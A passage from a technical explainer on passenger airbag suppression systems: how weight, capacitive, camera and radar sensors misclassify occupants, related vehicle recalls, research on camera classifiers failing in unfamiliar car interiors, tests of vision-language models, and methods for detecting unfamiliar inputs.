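Posture can also cause the opposite error. A Hyundai recall notice on the car-repair site RepairPal describes a system that could classify a small child on the front edge of the seat as an adult. Leverage could cause this. If the seat's front and rear mounts are 35 cm apart and a 22 kg child sits 5 cm ahead of the front ones, the front mounts carry about 25 kg, more than the child weighs, while the rear of the seat lifts slightly. Software that measured only the front load, and assumed it was half the passenger's weight, would calculate 50 kg. The airbag would then be ON for a child sitting close to the dashboard.

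An adult who reclines moves weight from the cushion to the backrest. Gauges under the seat frame still measure that weight, though it sits further back, but a bladder or pressure mat in the cushion does not. If a 52 kg woman rests 8 kg on the floor and 14 kg on the backrest, the cushion carries 30 kg, which is roughly the threshold early systems used to separate children from adults. The system is then likely to turn the airbag off by mistake. A camera-based system might make the same error, since a reclining passenger's head is lower and further from the dashboard than in most training images.

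Putting the feet on the dashboard also takes weight off the cushion, especially its front half. BMW's manual for the X3 M tells passengers to use the entire cushion and keep their feet on the floor so that the system can detect them. It also says the airbags may switch off for adults and older children in certain positions, in which case the passenger should change position, and move to the rear seat if that doesn't help. But with feet on the dashboard, a correct classification can be worse than a wrong one, because the airbag is then on and will inflate against the legs in a crash.

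An adult holding a child on their lap is heavy, conducts electricity and looks like an adult on camera. Most sensors will therefore classify the pair as an adult, and the airbag will be enabled with the child's head between the adult and the dashboard. Comparing the sensors' outputs would not reveal the danger, although a camera system designed to detect a second face might.

Researchers at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, a German university, expect automated driving to lead to more out-of-position sitting, because people who don't have to drive will do other things. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, has begun to test for some of these positions.

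### Coats, covers, water and phones

Some things mislead the system by changing what lies between the passenger and the sensor. This matters most for electrical sensors. A capacitive sensor measures how easily an alternating signal passes from an electrode in the cushion, through the passenger, to the car's metal body. The signal has to cross two gaps, one from the electrode to the passenger and another from the passenger to the metal. Each gap has a capacitance, and the sensor measures the total *C*:

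1/*C* = 1/*C*₁ + 1/*C*₂

Suppose both gaps have a capacitance of 100 picofarads, so the total is 50. A thick coat that doubles the distance between the electrode and an adult passenger cuts *C*₁ roughly in half, and the total falls to 33. The adult then produces a weaker signal, closer to a child's, and the system may switch the airbag OFF. A padded seat cover or a cushion has the same effect.

If the passenger touches bare metal, the second gap disappears and the total rises from 50 to 100. Something like this happened in 32,400 Subaru Imprezas of model year 2012. According to Subaru's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015), the control unit could register an abnormally high rise in capacitance if the passenger touched the metal seat-adjustment lever or used a phone or iPod plugged into the car's power outlet. The system could then shut down, with the airbag off and both the warning lamp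 and the OFF lamp lit. In its letter to owners, Subaru instead wrote that the system might wrongly classify the seat as empty.

Subaru found that the control unit's logic was too sensitive and replaced the unit. In effect, the logic rejected readings that looked implausible, including those from an adult charging a phone. The recall did not include the sportier versions of the same car, which weighed the passenger instead.

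BMW's warning about electronic devices applies only when a child restraint is on the seat. The manual gives no reason, but the airbags should be off for a child restraint, so the concern is presumably that a device such as a tablet will produce a signal like a person's and turn them on. In another car, a phone in an adult's hand can cause the opposite error and switch the airbag off.

Moisture could have the same effect as the tablet. Slightly salty water conducts electricity, so a soaked cushion can carry the signal from the electrode to the seat's metal frame even when no one is sitting on it. If a child restraint is on that cushion, the electrical sensor may register an adult.

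A soft cushion flattens the two peaks that a person's sit bones produce on a pressure mat. BMW prohibits ball mats, which would replace those peaks with dozens of small ones. A coat adds only a kilogram or two, so it hardly affects a weight sensor. It changes a camera image more, because a snowsuit makes a child's outline much larger.

The seat itself can also be unfamiliar to the system. In 2023 the supplier IEE told Hyundai that certain Palisades with suede seats had left the factory with sensor software meant for leather. According to Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the system might fail to detect the passenger and keep the airbag OFF. Only 63 cars were involved, and Hyundai knew of no injuries. The car, seat and sensor were all standard, but the calibration was so narrow that a different seat covering could cause the system to miss a passenger.

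Accessories added after a car leaves the factory can also mislead the system. The distributor Southeast Toyota added leather covers, seat heaters and headrest DVD players to new cars, and it may not have tested the sensor's calibration afterwards. According to the notice in Autoblog's *Toyota recalls slew of models for possible airbag calibration* (2013), the airbag might not deploy, or it might deploy in a way that did not suit the passenger's size and position. The distributor's filing covered 3,235 vehicles. Owners who buy seat covers online have no comparable way to test the sensor's calibration.

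Poor calibration can also cause the more dangerous error, even without any unusual covering. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 21V-185 covers Hyundai Santa Fes in which a badly calibrated module could leave the airbag on with a child restraint in the seat. An attentive parent could notice the error because the OFF lamp would stay dark.

### Bags, dogs and new child seats

A heavy bag alone on the seat is mostly a nuisance. A weight sensor may classify it as a child, which keeps the airbag OFF, or as an adult, which lets the airbag deploy needlessly in a crash. Nissan's bulletin puts bags, children, child restraints and small adults in one category, with the airbag OFF. This is sensible because the software never has to distinguish a bag from a child, but by design it leaves some small adults without an airbag.

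A bag on a child's lap is dangerous when it adds enough weight for the system to turn the airbag on. A 22 kg child holding a 10 kg school bag puts more than 30 kg on the seat, which is above the threshold of the early systems, so the airbag may be on. A bag under the seat can cause the opposite error. If it pushes up against the seat frame, it carries part of the load, and gauges below the frame register a lighter passenger. BMW warns owners not to put anything under the seat that could press on it.

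A large dog can weigh as much as a child or a small adult. Its body conducts electricity, although only its paws may touch the cushion. It also breathes, so a radar that detects breathing will register a living occupant. If the system sets the airbag ON, the dog is at risk. It is worse if a child shares the seat, because the system measures their combined weight.

New child restraints are a more serious problem. Cars often stay on the road for more than a decade, while manufacturers keep introducing new restraints. A new model may have a heavier shell that brings the total weight closer to an adult's, or a base with rounded edges that leaves a softer print on a pressure mat. Metal parts near the cushion can change an electrical reading, and a camera may never have recorded a shell of that shape or color. Any of these differences could leave the airbag ON.

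BMW claims only that the system "generally detects" children in a restraint, and the manual mentions in particular the restraints that NHTSA requires. A parent who buys a different restraint has less assurance that the system will detect the child.

In *SVIRO* (2020), Dias Da Cruz, Wasenmüller and colleagues treat new child seats as a central problem for cameras. Two of these researchers worked at IEE, the supplier in both Hyundai recalls. The team built a set of 25,000 computer-generated scenes of rear seats in ten cars, and deliberately used different people, restraints and objects for training and testing. The training and test sets each have only two child seats and one infant seat. The training objects are two bags, a cardboard box and a cup, while the test objects are another bag, a paper bag, pillows and a box of bottles.

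The researchers label each seat as one of seven classes, including one for everyday objects. A classifier with such a class can at least label a bag correctly, and it might label a pet as an object too. The researchers left out children without a restraint, so no class covers them.

### Sunlight, darkness and a different car

Light affects only cameras. Ordinary cameras don't work in the dark, which is why Dias Da Cruz and colleagues prefer an infrared one, but low sun can overpower an infrared camera. Low sun also casts the shadow of a window pillar across the seat, and the shadow's border is a strong edge unrelated to the passenger. The resulting error can wrongly enable the airbag or wrongly suppress it.

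The view through the window can also mislead the system. A network learns whatever helps it separate the classes in its training images, and this can include the background. If most of the pictures with child seats came from one sunny parking lot, the network might partly rely on bright windows to recognize a child seat, and perform worse in a garage.

A different car interior can also mislead the system, and the difference is permanent. Another car model has different upholstery, headrests and windows, and its camera views the seat from another angle. Dias Da Cruz and colleagues write that manufacturers have to repeat the recordings for every new model, which is expensive, and that networks trained in few surroundings perform poorly in new ones. For a weight sensor, a new interior mostly means a new seat, with different foam, rails and belt anchors. Engineers can correct for these differences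 if they recalibrate the sensor.

### A covered carrier through every sensor

In winter, a parent might put a rear-facing infant carrier on the front seat, pull the belt as tight as possible and lay a thick blanket over the top. The correct airbag status is OFF. The carrier and infant together weigh 15 kg, and the belt can add the equivalent of another 30 kg.

| Sensor | What the blanket changes | What the tight belt changes | Likely airbag status |
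|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gauges, belt attached to the car's body | Almost nothing | Raises the load to about 45 kg, close to a small woman's | May be ON |
| Weight gauges, belt attached to the seat above them | Almost nothing | Nothing, if no part bends | OFF |
| Bladder in the cushion | Almost nothing | Raises the load to about 45 kg | May be ON |
| Pressure mat | Blurs the edges of the base if it also lies underneath | Raises the load but sharpens the edges | OFF if the software uses shape, possibly ON if it relies on load |
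| Electrical sensor | Nothing if dry; may raise the signal if wet and touching the cushion | Little, since plastic still separates the infant from the cushion | OFF if dry |
| Ordinary or infrared camera | Hides the infant and the shell | Little; the blanket may hide the belt | Unpredictable |
| Depth camera | Turns the shell into a smooth mound | Little | Unpredictable |
| Radar | Little if dry | Nothing | OFF if it recognizes a small breathing body |

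Belting an infant carrier tightly misleads sensors that measure force, and a blanket over the infant misleads those that use light. An electrical sensor works well here if the seat is dry, because it doesn't depend on the carrier's weight or appearance. Radar has the best chance of detecting the infant through the blanket, though the software may misjudge the infant's size.

In the table, gauges below a seat-mounted belt do well because the forces cancel. The Nissan Sentra recall shows how this can fail. In July 2015 NHTSA told Nissan that the system had failed to classify a child restraint correctly in several installations at a test laboratory. When engineers took the seat apart, they found the belt buckle and its bracket bent. Nissan said the laboratory had repeatedly overtightened the belt. The bending was slight, but it left a lasting stress on the sensor, and the airbag could then stay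 ON with a child restraint in the seat.

Nissan maintained that the car complied with the rules. It said that the belt forces in those tests exceeded the limits in the official procedure, that all 1,252 installations in its own certification tests had passed, and that it knew of no such case on the road. It still recalled 645,898 cars to reinforce the bracket and reprogram the software.

Both sides have a point. If the 1,252 installations had been a random sample of what parents do, a perfect record would imply with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in 400 fails. But these installations were presumably within the specified belt forces, whereas parents have no gauge that shows the force and are usually advised to make the belt tight. Nissan's strongest argument is that its owner's manual warns against putting a child restraint in the front, but suppression exists for parents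 who ignore that warning.

### Why combinations are harder to list

An engineer can test a single odd object, such as a cello, by putting it on the seat and seeing what the system does. Combinations of ordinary conditions are harder to test because there are so many. If ten conditions have three variants each, including the restraint, the belt tension, the blanket, the seat cover, the light and the position of the seat, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At five minutes each, testing them all would take about 4,900 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, for one car.

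Testing each condition separately can miss failures, because small effects can add up. In a hypothetical system that turns the airbag ON at 40 kg, an infant carrier with a normal belt produces a reading of 33 kg. A tighter belt adds 5 kg, and a diaper bag on top of the carrier adds 4 kg. Either one alone keeps the reading below 40 kg, so the airbag stays OFF and the system passes both tests. Together they raise the reading to 42 kg, and the airbag turns ON in front of the infant.

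Testing every pair of conditions would catch this example and take far fewer tests. Ten conditions with three variants each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations, for a total of 405. This approach could still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

Ordinary conditions also tend to occur together. Cold weather, for example, brings blankets, thick coats, wet seats and low sun. Multiplying the separate frequencies of such conditions therefore underestimates how often they combine. If one carrier in 20 had a blanket over it and one belt in 20 was too tight, multiplying would give one trip in 400 with both, which is correct only if the two are unrelated.

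To create variety, Dias Da Cruz and colleagues placed people and objects at random, turned some infant seats around, raised or lowered the carrier handles and varied the light. But they didn't fasten seat belts in any scene, so a classifier trained only on these images would have had no examples of a belt across a carrier.

The order of events matters as well. In the Nissan cars, the error depended on what happened as the passenger sat down, so a minute later she might have been sitting normally with her airbag off.

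## How far accuracy falls with new objects and new cars

SVIRO, the 2020 set of computer-generated rear-seat scenes, can be used to measure how much accuracy a camera classifier loses when the car or its contents change. Dias Da Cruz and colleagues rendered 2,000 training scenes and 500 test scenes in each of ten interiors, including a BMW i3, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Hilux. The training scenes contain the same people, child seats and objects in every car, and the test scenes contain a second set. For a classifier trained on one car, only the interior is new in another car's training scenes, while both the interior and its contents are new in that car's test scenes.

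The seven classes are an empty seat, an infant in an infant seat, a child in a child seat, an adult, an everyday object, an empty infant seat and an empty child seat. The team scanned child seats that were on the market and gave each one a fixed fabric, as if photographing the real product. To imitate an infrared camera, they put a red lamp beside the virtual camera and kept only the red channel of the image. This is a rough approximation, since real materials can look different in infrared.

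### Training in one BMW, testing in two other cars

In their first experiment, Dias Da Cruz and colleagues started with common image networks that were pre-trained to classify everyday photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. They fine-tuned these networks by continuing the training on images from the BMW X5, then tested them on new people, seats and objects in the X5, the BMW i3 and a Hyundai Tucson.

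They also repeated the experiment after replacing half of the X5 training scenes with versions with random, often unrealistic surfaces and backgrounds. *Towards Reliable Computer Vision Feature Extraction by Novel Autoencoder Methods*, a doctoral thesis by Dias Da Cruz (2022), lists the results. The table shows the percentage of seats classified correctly, first with the standard training scenes and then with half of them replaced.

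| Network | X5 | i3 | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75 → 88 | 44 → 58 | 31 → 46 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81 → 85 | 50 → 60 | 39 → 75 |
| SqueezeNet | 80 → 85 | 50 → 54 | 32 → 44 |
| MobileNet | 82 → 88 | 57 → 70 | 48 → 71 |

With standard training, the networks misclassified about a fifth of the seats even in the X5, and more than half in the Tucson. According to the thesis, 565 of the 1,500 seats in the Tucson test are empty, so a program that always answered "empty" would score 38 percent. Two of the four networks scored lower than that, and another scored barely higher. The X5 scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the X5 test scenes to choose which version of each network to keep.

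The loss is not limited to neural networks. An older method, which described each image by the directions of its edges and classified it with a support vector machine, did no better. It scored 69 percent in the X5, 41 percent in the i3 and 35 percent in the Tucson.

The random surfaces helped every network in every car, which suggests that the networks had been relying on texture. The evidence is clearer in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns every pixel to a class. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the area the two cover together. For infant seats, replacing standard training with training on the random surfaces raised this score from 30 to 82 percent in the X5 test and from 17 to 78 percent in the Tucson.

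The two versions of the training differed in the variety of surfaces and backgrounds, and neither included the shape of the infant seat in the test scenes. With standard training, the network could recognize an infant seat by the fabric of the only one in its examples, and it failed when a different seat had a different fabric. Random fabrics made that shortcut useless, so the network had to rely more on shape. Dias Da Cruz and colleagues point out that Geirhos and others had already found a similar reliance on texture in networks trained on ImageNet. Because the surfaces and backgrounds changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

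Random textures recovered much less of the lost accuracy for everyday objects. The segmentation score for these objects rose from 14 to 61 percent in the X5, but only from 5 to 15 percent in the Tucson. The researchers suspect the remaining loss comes from the structure of the interior, since a network doesn't learn about a bench of another shape from seeing the old bench in new colors.

### Familiar occupants in nine unfamiliar cars

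In *Autoencoder Based Inter-Vehicle Generalization for In-Cabin Occupant Classification* (2021), Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues separated the effect of new cars from that of new objects. They trained each network on one car and tested it in the nine others, at first with the same people, child seats and objects. They also altered the training images much more strongly than before, by shifting the perspective, inverting the brightness, changing the contrast and adding noise. The perspective changes helped most, probably because the camera views the bench from a different position in each car.

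The table shows results for training on the Tesla. VGG-16 is a widely used image network with 16 layers, and "from scratch" means without pre-training. The figures for new objects in individual cars come from the thesis.

| Trained on the Tesla | Familiar objects: Tucson | Tiguan | Average of nine cars | New objects: Tucson | Tiguan | Average of nine cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, pre-trained | 98.6% | 78.8% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 50.4% | 61.8% |
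| VGG-16, from scratch | 89.7% | 59.4% | 78.3% | 61.7% | 39.2% | 50.6% |
| Autoencoder, from scratch | 94.7% | 65.7% | 86.6% | 65.0% | 49.8% | 58.0% |

With only familiar objects on the seats, the pre-trained VGG-16 made about fifteen times as many errors in the Volkswagen Tiguan as in the Tucson. The researchers attribute the poor result to the Tiguan's rear seats, which have a pattern and a color contrast that none of the other cars has.

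Pre-training raised the average by almost 16 points. A network pre-trained on a huge variety of photographs starts with filters that work on many backgrounds, whereas one trained from scratch has only processed images of a single Tesla. But licenses may forbid companies from using pre-trained networks in a product, which is one reason the researchers looked for a method that works without pre-training.

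### Redrawing an unknown interior as the known one

The method uses an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses a 128-by-128-pixel image into 64 numbers and a decoder that redraws the image from them. A small classifier uses the same 64 numbers to assign a class to each of the three rear seats.

During training, the encoder receives an altered image, with a shifted perspective, changed contrast and noise, but the decoder has to produce the clean original. Training minimizes this loss:

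*L* = *r*(*x*, *h*(*g*(*x̂*))) − *γ* Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*) log *c*ᵢ(*g*(*x̂*))

*x* is the clean image, *x̂* the altered one, *g* the encoder and *h* the decoder. The function *r* measures how far the redrawn image is from the clean one, for example by the squared difference of their pixels. The second term is the usual −log penalty for classification, summed over the left, middle and right seats, where *c*ᵢ is the classifier's output for seat *i*, and *p*ᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. *γ* sets how much classification counts relative to redrawing. The researchers set it to 75 with the squared difference and 1 with the other measures.

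The method takes advantage of the narrow training data. Every clean image shows the same Tesla bench, so the decoder learns to draw that bench whatever the encoder receives. Given pictures from a Lexus or a Hilux, the autoencoder replaced the rear seats with the Tesla's and adjusted the perspective to match. The people were often blurred, and the Tiguan was again the hardest case.

This should also help the classifier. If altered versions of a scene all have to lead to the same clean drawing, they should produce similar lists of 64 numbers, and those lists can then hold less detail about the background. With familiar objects, the best autoencoder averaged 86.6 percent accuracy across the nine cars. The six ordinary networks averaged between 70 and 80 percent when trained from scratch and between 83 and 94 percent with pre-training.

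A convincing redrawn image does not prove that the classifier will work, because the classifier never receives that image. In the version that redraws images best, the encoder also passes the decoder the positions of its strongest responses. Dias Da Cruz dropped this shortcut in the later chapters of the thesis because it lets some of the information about the scene bypass the 64 numbers.

### When the objects are new as well

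Replacing the familiar people, seats and objects with new ones lowered the pre-trained VGG-16's accuracy by another 32 points on average, and it misclassified 38 percent of seats. Averaged over all eight training cars, the pre-trained networks scored 52 to 60 percent, the autoencoders 51 to 54 percent, and the ordinary networks trained from scratch 45 to 51 percent. The autoencoders' advantage over the ordinary networks had shrunk to a few points.

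Some of these errors, such as labeling an empty infant seat as a bag, would not matter for an airbag. The scores for new restraints come from only three products, and three others might have been easier or harder to classify. Still, the result fits the texture experiment, in which a network trained on one infant seat failed on a different one.

### Why good results in several cars did not predict the next

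A classifier that scores well in a few cars can score much worse in the next one. In the 2021 results, a pre-trained DenseNet-121, trained on the Tesla and tested with familiar objects, scored 99.4 percent in the i3 and 96.7 percent in the X5, but 77.4 percent in the Renault Zoe, which like the i3 has only two rear seats. The pre-trained VGG-16 scored 98.2 percent in the Zoe.

Choosing between networks is just as uncertain. When trained from scratch, ResNet-50 was more accurate than MobileNet in six of the nine cars but seven points less accurate in the Mercedes A-Class. In the X5 experiment, two versions of DenseNet-121 were trained with the half-random scenes and differed only in how many layers the researchers fine-tuned. One scored 92 percent in the X5, 76 percent in the i3 and 60 percent in the Tucson, while the other scored 85, 60 and 75 percent. The version that did better in both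 the X5 and the i3 was therefore the worse choice for the Tucson.

The underlying problem is that thousands of images from one car are still only one example of an interior. DenseNet's nine scores average 88.8 percent, with a standard deviation of about 7.3 points between cars. If scores followed a bell curve and the nine cars were a random sample, the range that should contain the score in a tenth car 95 percent of the time would be

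88.8 ± 2.31 × 7.3 × √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 88.8 ± 18 points,

or anything from 71 percent to the maximum. Treating the roughly 18,000 scenes as independent would instead give a margin of half a point around the average, which says almost nothing about the next car.

A model can make different errors in different cars even when its accuracy is about the same. An autoencoder trained on the Tesla was about equally accurate in the Ford Escape, the Hilux and the Lexus. In the Escape it labeled many adults and objects as empty seats, in the Hilux it labeled more occupied infant seats as unoccupied, and in the Lexus it labeled more seats as holding a person. On a front seat, the Escape errors would leave adults without an airbag. The Hilux errors would be harmless if the car kept the airbag OFF for every child restraint, while some of the Lexus errors could turn it ON in front of a child. Dias Da Cruz and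 colleagues conclude that none of their methods can guarantee similar behavior in a new car, even after tests in several others.

### Real infrared images

The researchers repeated the comparison with real infrared images from a BMW X5 and a Volkswagen Sharan, training on one car's images and testing on the other's. Pre-trained networks scored 80 to 95 percent, autoencoders 72 to 88 percent, and ordinary networks trained from scratch 57 to 78 percent. The three methods ranked in the same order as with synthetic images, which supports using SVIRO to compare methods.

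Accuracy also depended heavily on how the networks were trained. In another chapter of the thesis, Dias Da Cruz altered the training images only by flipping them left to right. Pre-trained networks then scored 63 to 88 percent in the car they had trained on and 4 to 67 percent in the other one. Four percent is far below what guessing among four classes would achieve, so this test probably counted a scene as correct only if the network classified all three seats correctly. This stricter scoring may explain part of the gap between the two chapters' results. Training on the X5 also worked much better than training on the Sharan, and Dias Da Cruz does not explain why.

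The best remedy was to add synthetic scenes with no car in them to the training data. Dias Da Cruz placed people and child seats in front of hundreds of different backgrounds, so that a network could not rely on any one of them. A pre-trained ResNet-50 trained on these scenes and real X5 images scored 81.5 percent in the unfamiliar Sharan. The same kind of network scored 53 percent when trained on the X5 images alone, in a slightly different training run.

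Leaving children in child seats out of the test raised the score from 81.5 to 94.3 percent. The thesis reports that networks trained partly on synthetic images classified most of these children as adults, an error that would turn the airbag on for a child in the front passenger seat. The synthetic children were small and sat in large, clearly visible seats, but the real ones often hid most of the seat and were sometimes nearly as big as adults. The supplier IEE had also labeled some children on boosters as adults, which added to the confusion between children and adults.

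### How much these results can bear

These experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and were deliberately hard. The networks had to learn from images of one or two cars, whereas a supplier can collect images from dozens and recalibrate for each new model. Accuracy in a production car should therefore be much better than 60 percent. The networks were also small by today's standards, and the synthetic people had neutral faces and a limited set of poses.

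A further limitation is that the thesis deals mainly with the rear bench. The front passenger seat has a dashboard in front of it, its position is adjustable, and the camera's view of it is different. In the only experiment that comes close to this setting, Dias Da Cruz trained networks entirely on the synthetic scenes without a car and tested them on TICaM, a set of real images of the front seats of a single vehicle. An ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50 averaged 78 percent accuracy. An autoencoder built on the same network averaged 84 percent after learning to redraw each scene as a different scene with the same classes of occupant. Both figures are best cases, because Dias Da Cruz chose the stage of each training run that scored highest on the test images.

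Another approach is to remove the car's interior from the image before classifying. Drygala, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry*, collected 1,300 real images from 13 cars and trained a network to cut out people, child seats and objects. A classifier that received only these cutouts could not be misled by a patterned bench. The network produced good outlines after training on just 1,100 images, but the researchers did not test whether the cutouts made a classifier work better in a new car.

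### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and produce a text answer. They are trained on vast numbers of captioned images, so they aren't initially limited to one car's upholstery or a fixed list of classes. In principle, such a model could recognize a cello on the seat even if its car training data included no cellos.

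In *Scalable Object Detection in the Car Interior With Vision Foundation Models*, Schmidt, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect everyday objects, such as backpacks and wallets, in 223 photographs taken in a BMW. Their score gives credit for naming an object and its location and subtracts a point for each reported object that isn't there. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 70 percent of the maximum without special training. LLaVA 1.5, a much smaller open model, reached 18 percent before fine-tuning on photographs from the same car and 89 percent after. GPT-4o reported one nonexistent object for about every 2.4 it detected correctly, and the fine-tuned LLaVA reported one for every 7.

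Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the 89 percent figure may be too high. The researchers say they duplicated images of rare objects before splitting the data, so copies of the same photograph could be in both the training and test sets. They also say they have not established whether the results hold in other cabins. Their design runs part of the model on a remote server, which would make it unreliable for airbag decisions because the car can lose its connection.

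Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, tested newer models on rendered scenes of one car. Each model answered twelve questions per scene, including whether there was a child seat, whether a child was in it and which way it faced. On randomly generated scenes, GPT-5-Chat made at least one error in 72 percent of scenes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 38 percent, and two BMW prototypes in 37 and 30 percent. The error rate per question is lower. If errors on the twelve questions were independent, a model that made an error in 30 percent of scenes would have answered only about 3 percent of the questions wrongly.

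The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the scenes that cause the most errors. This raised the share of scenes with an error to 60–88 percent across the same four models. Because the algorithm selects for difficult scenes, these figures don't estimate accuracy in everyday use, but they show that a random test can miss many combinations that cause errors. To check the rendering, the team rebuilt 53 scenes in a real car with a doll as the baby. One of the BMW prototypes was right in both versions or wrong in both for 89 percent of the answers.

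None of these tests measures how much accuracy falls from one car to another, because each used a single interior. The dataset in *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles* (2026) also uses a single interior, that of a German city bus. A general model not trained on a particular car is at least not tuned to that car's background, and such tuning was the main weakness of the SVIRO networks. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

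Misjudging which way the baby seat faced was the most common error for Gemini and both BMW prototypes, making up as much as 45 percent of their mistakes, and the second most common for GPT-5-Chat. This error would be harmless in a car that keeps the airbag OFF for every child restraint, but in a car that turns it ON for forward-facing seats, it could leave an infant in a rear-facing seat in front of an active airbag.

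## How a system can detect that an input is unfamiliar

No training set covers every car, child seat and object, so a system also needs to detect inputs that its classifier is likely to get wrong. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is. If the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the classifier's result instead of using it to set the airbag status. Designers decide separately what the car does after a rejection.

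### Why a classifier can be confident about a washing machine

Softmax has no probability for "none of these", so the most useful result for a washing machine on the seat would be an even split across the four classes. Giving each class 25 percent would show that something was wrong. But the network is trained only to separate its known classes, not to produce an even split for other objects.

Each class's score is a weighted sum of the features, so the gap between two scores is one too, leaving out a constant:

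*s*_adult − *s*_restraint = (*w*_adult − *w*_restraint) · *z*

where *z* is the feature vector and the *w* are the learned weights. Suppose the feature with the most weight measures how much of the backrest the occupant covers. A typical adult produces a gap of 2, which gives "adult" a probability of 88 percent if the other two classes barely count. A washing machine covers more of the backrest than any person does. If it doubles the gap to 4, the probability rises to 98 percent, and the network is more confident about the machine than about the adult.

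*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A classifier trained only on pictures of cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that has some feature separating the two animals. More pictures of cats and dogs wouldn't help, because training on them doesn't require the network to learn what distinguishes an airplane from both.

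### How researchers measure a detector

The most common measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.9. Matching each unfamiliar input with each familiar one gives six pairs, and the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 83 percent.

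A perfect detector reaches 100 percent, and random guessing gives 50 percent. Below 50 percent, the detector tends to rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. Reversing the ranking would fix this on one test but worsen the results on any test where the ranking was already right.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in a car has to use a single one. Researchers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95 percent acceptance, or FPR95. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. A lower rate is better, and a score that carries no information gives a rate of 95 percent.

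### Scores from a single output

The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the highest softmax probability:

MSP(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ(*x*)

The system rejects an input if this value is too low. With a threshold of 70 percent, it would reject an image that the classifier labeled as a child restraint at 63 percent. The method needs almost no extra computing, but the system would accept the washing machine at 98 percent.

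Two variants use the scores from before softmax, because softmax discards their overall level. One uses the highest score, and the other, the energy score, is based on log Σ exp(*s*ₖ). The two sets of scores in the earlier example have identical percentages, but the highest score is 3 in one and −3.5 in the other, so a detector that uses the highest score can tell them apart.

The variants have the same weakness in practice. Li and colleagues tested these three scores, and a fourth based on entropy, on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. The average FPR95 was above 60 percent, so the detectors accepted most of the unfamiliar images. They did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures.

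The scores also mistook familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many familiar ImageNet photographs show several objects, and the networks were uncertain which one to name. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 60 percent. An occupant classifier would have the same problem with a tall twelve-year-old who could pass for a small adult. All of these scores measure doubt about which known class is right, rather than whether any of them is.

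### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. The networks should agree on familiar images, since all of them learned from similar ones, but they may disagree on an image of a washing machine because their training didn't determine how to classify it.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, and here it stays on during use. The system runs the same image through the network many times, each time with a different random mask that determines which units are off. Both methods average the probabilities from *M* runs and compute the normalized entropy of the average:

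*p̄*ₖ = (1/*M*) Σₘ *p*ₖ⁽ᵐ⁾

*H*(*p̄*) = −(1/log *K*) Σₖ *p̄*ₖ log *p̄*ₖ

*K* is the number of classes. *H* is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if every class has the same share.

Suppose that ten of twenty runs give "adult" 100 percent and the other ten give "child restraint" 100 percent. Each run alone has an entropy of zero, which means complete certainty. The average gives each of these two classes 50 percent. With four possible classes, its normalized entropy is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5, so averaging shows uncertainty that is not visible in any single run.

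The tall twelve-year-old could produce the same 0.5 if every run gave 50 percent to "child" and 50 percent to "adult". Subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs from this 0.5 separates the two cases. The result is still 0.5 in the first case, where the runs disagree, but zero for the twelve-year-old, where every run gives the same probabilities.

Even this difference is an imperfect sign of novelty, because it shrinks as the training set grows, including for objects that are still missing from the data. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks with this kind of uncertainty, and it got worse at detecting other things with more training images. Ten networks trained on millions of pictures of ordinary passengers could all make the same mistake about a washing machine.

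### Distance and redrawing error

A detector can also use the features directly. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much the features normally vary:

*D*(*x*) = minₖ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)

Here *μ*ₖ is the average feature vector of class *k*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features normally vary. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and an input differs from the average by 2 in both, the distance is 1² + 4² = 17, of which 16 comes from the feature that normally varies less.

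This score should flag the washing machine in the earlier example, because its main feature is well beyond any adult's. The score fails if the network never learned a feature that distinguishes the unfamiliar input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7 percent, barely better than chance, because the features that distinguish cats from trucks don't distinguish cats from dogs.

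Computing the distance with only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, finding these directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that helped detect one kind made other kinds harder to detect.

Reconstruction error needs no classes at all. The detector measures how badly an autoencoder that learned from familiar inputs redraws a new one, with *g* again as the encoder and *h* as the decoder:

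*E*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *h*(*g*(*x*))‖²

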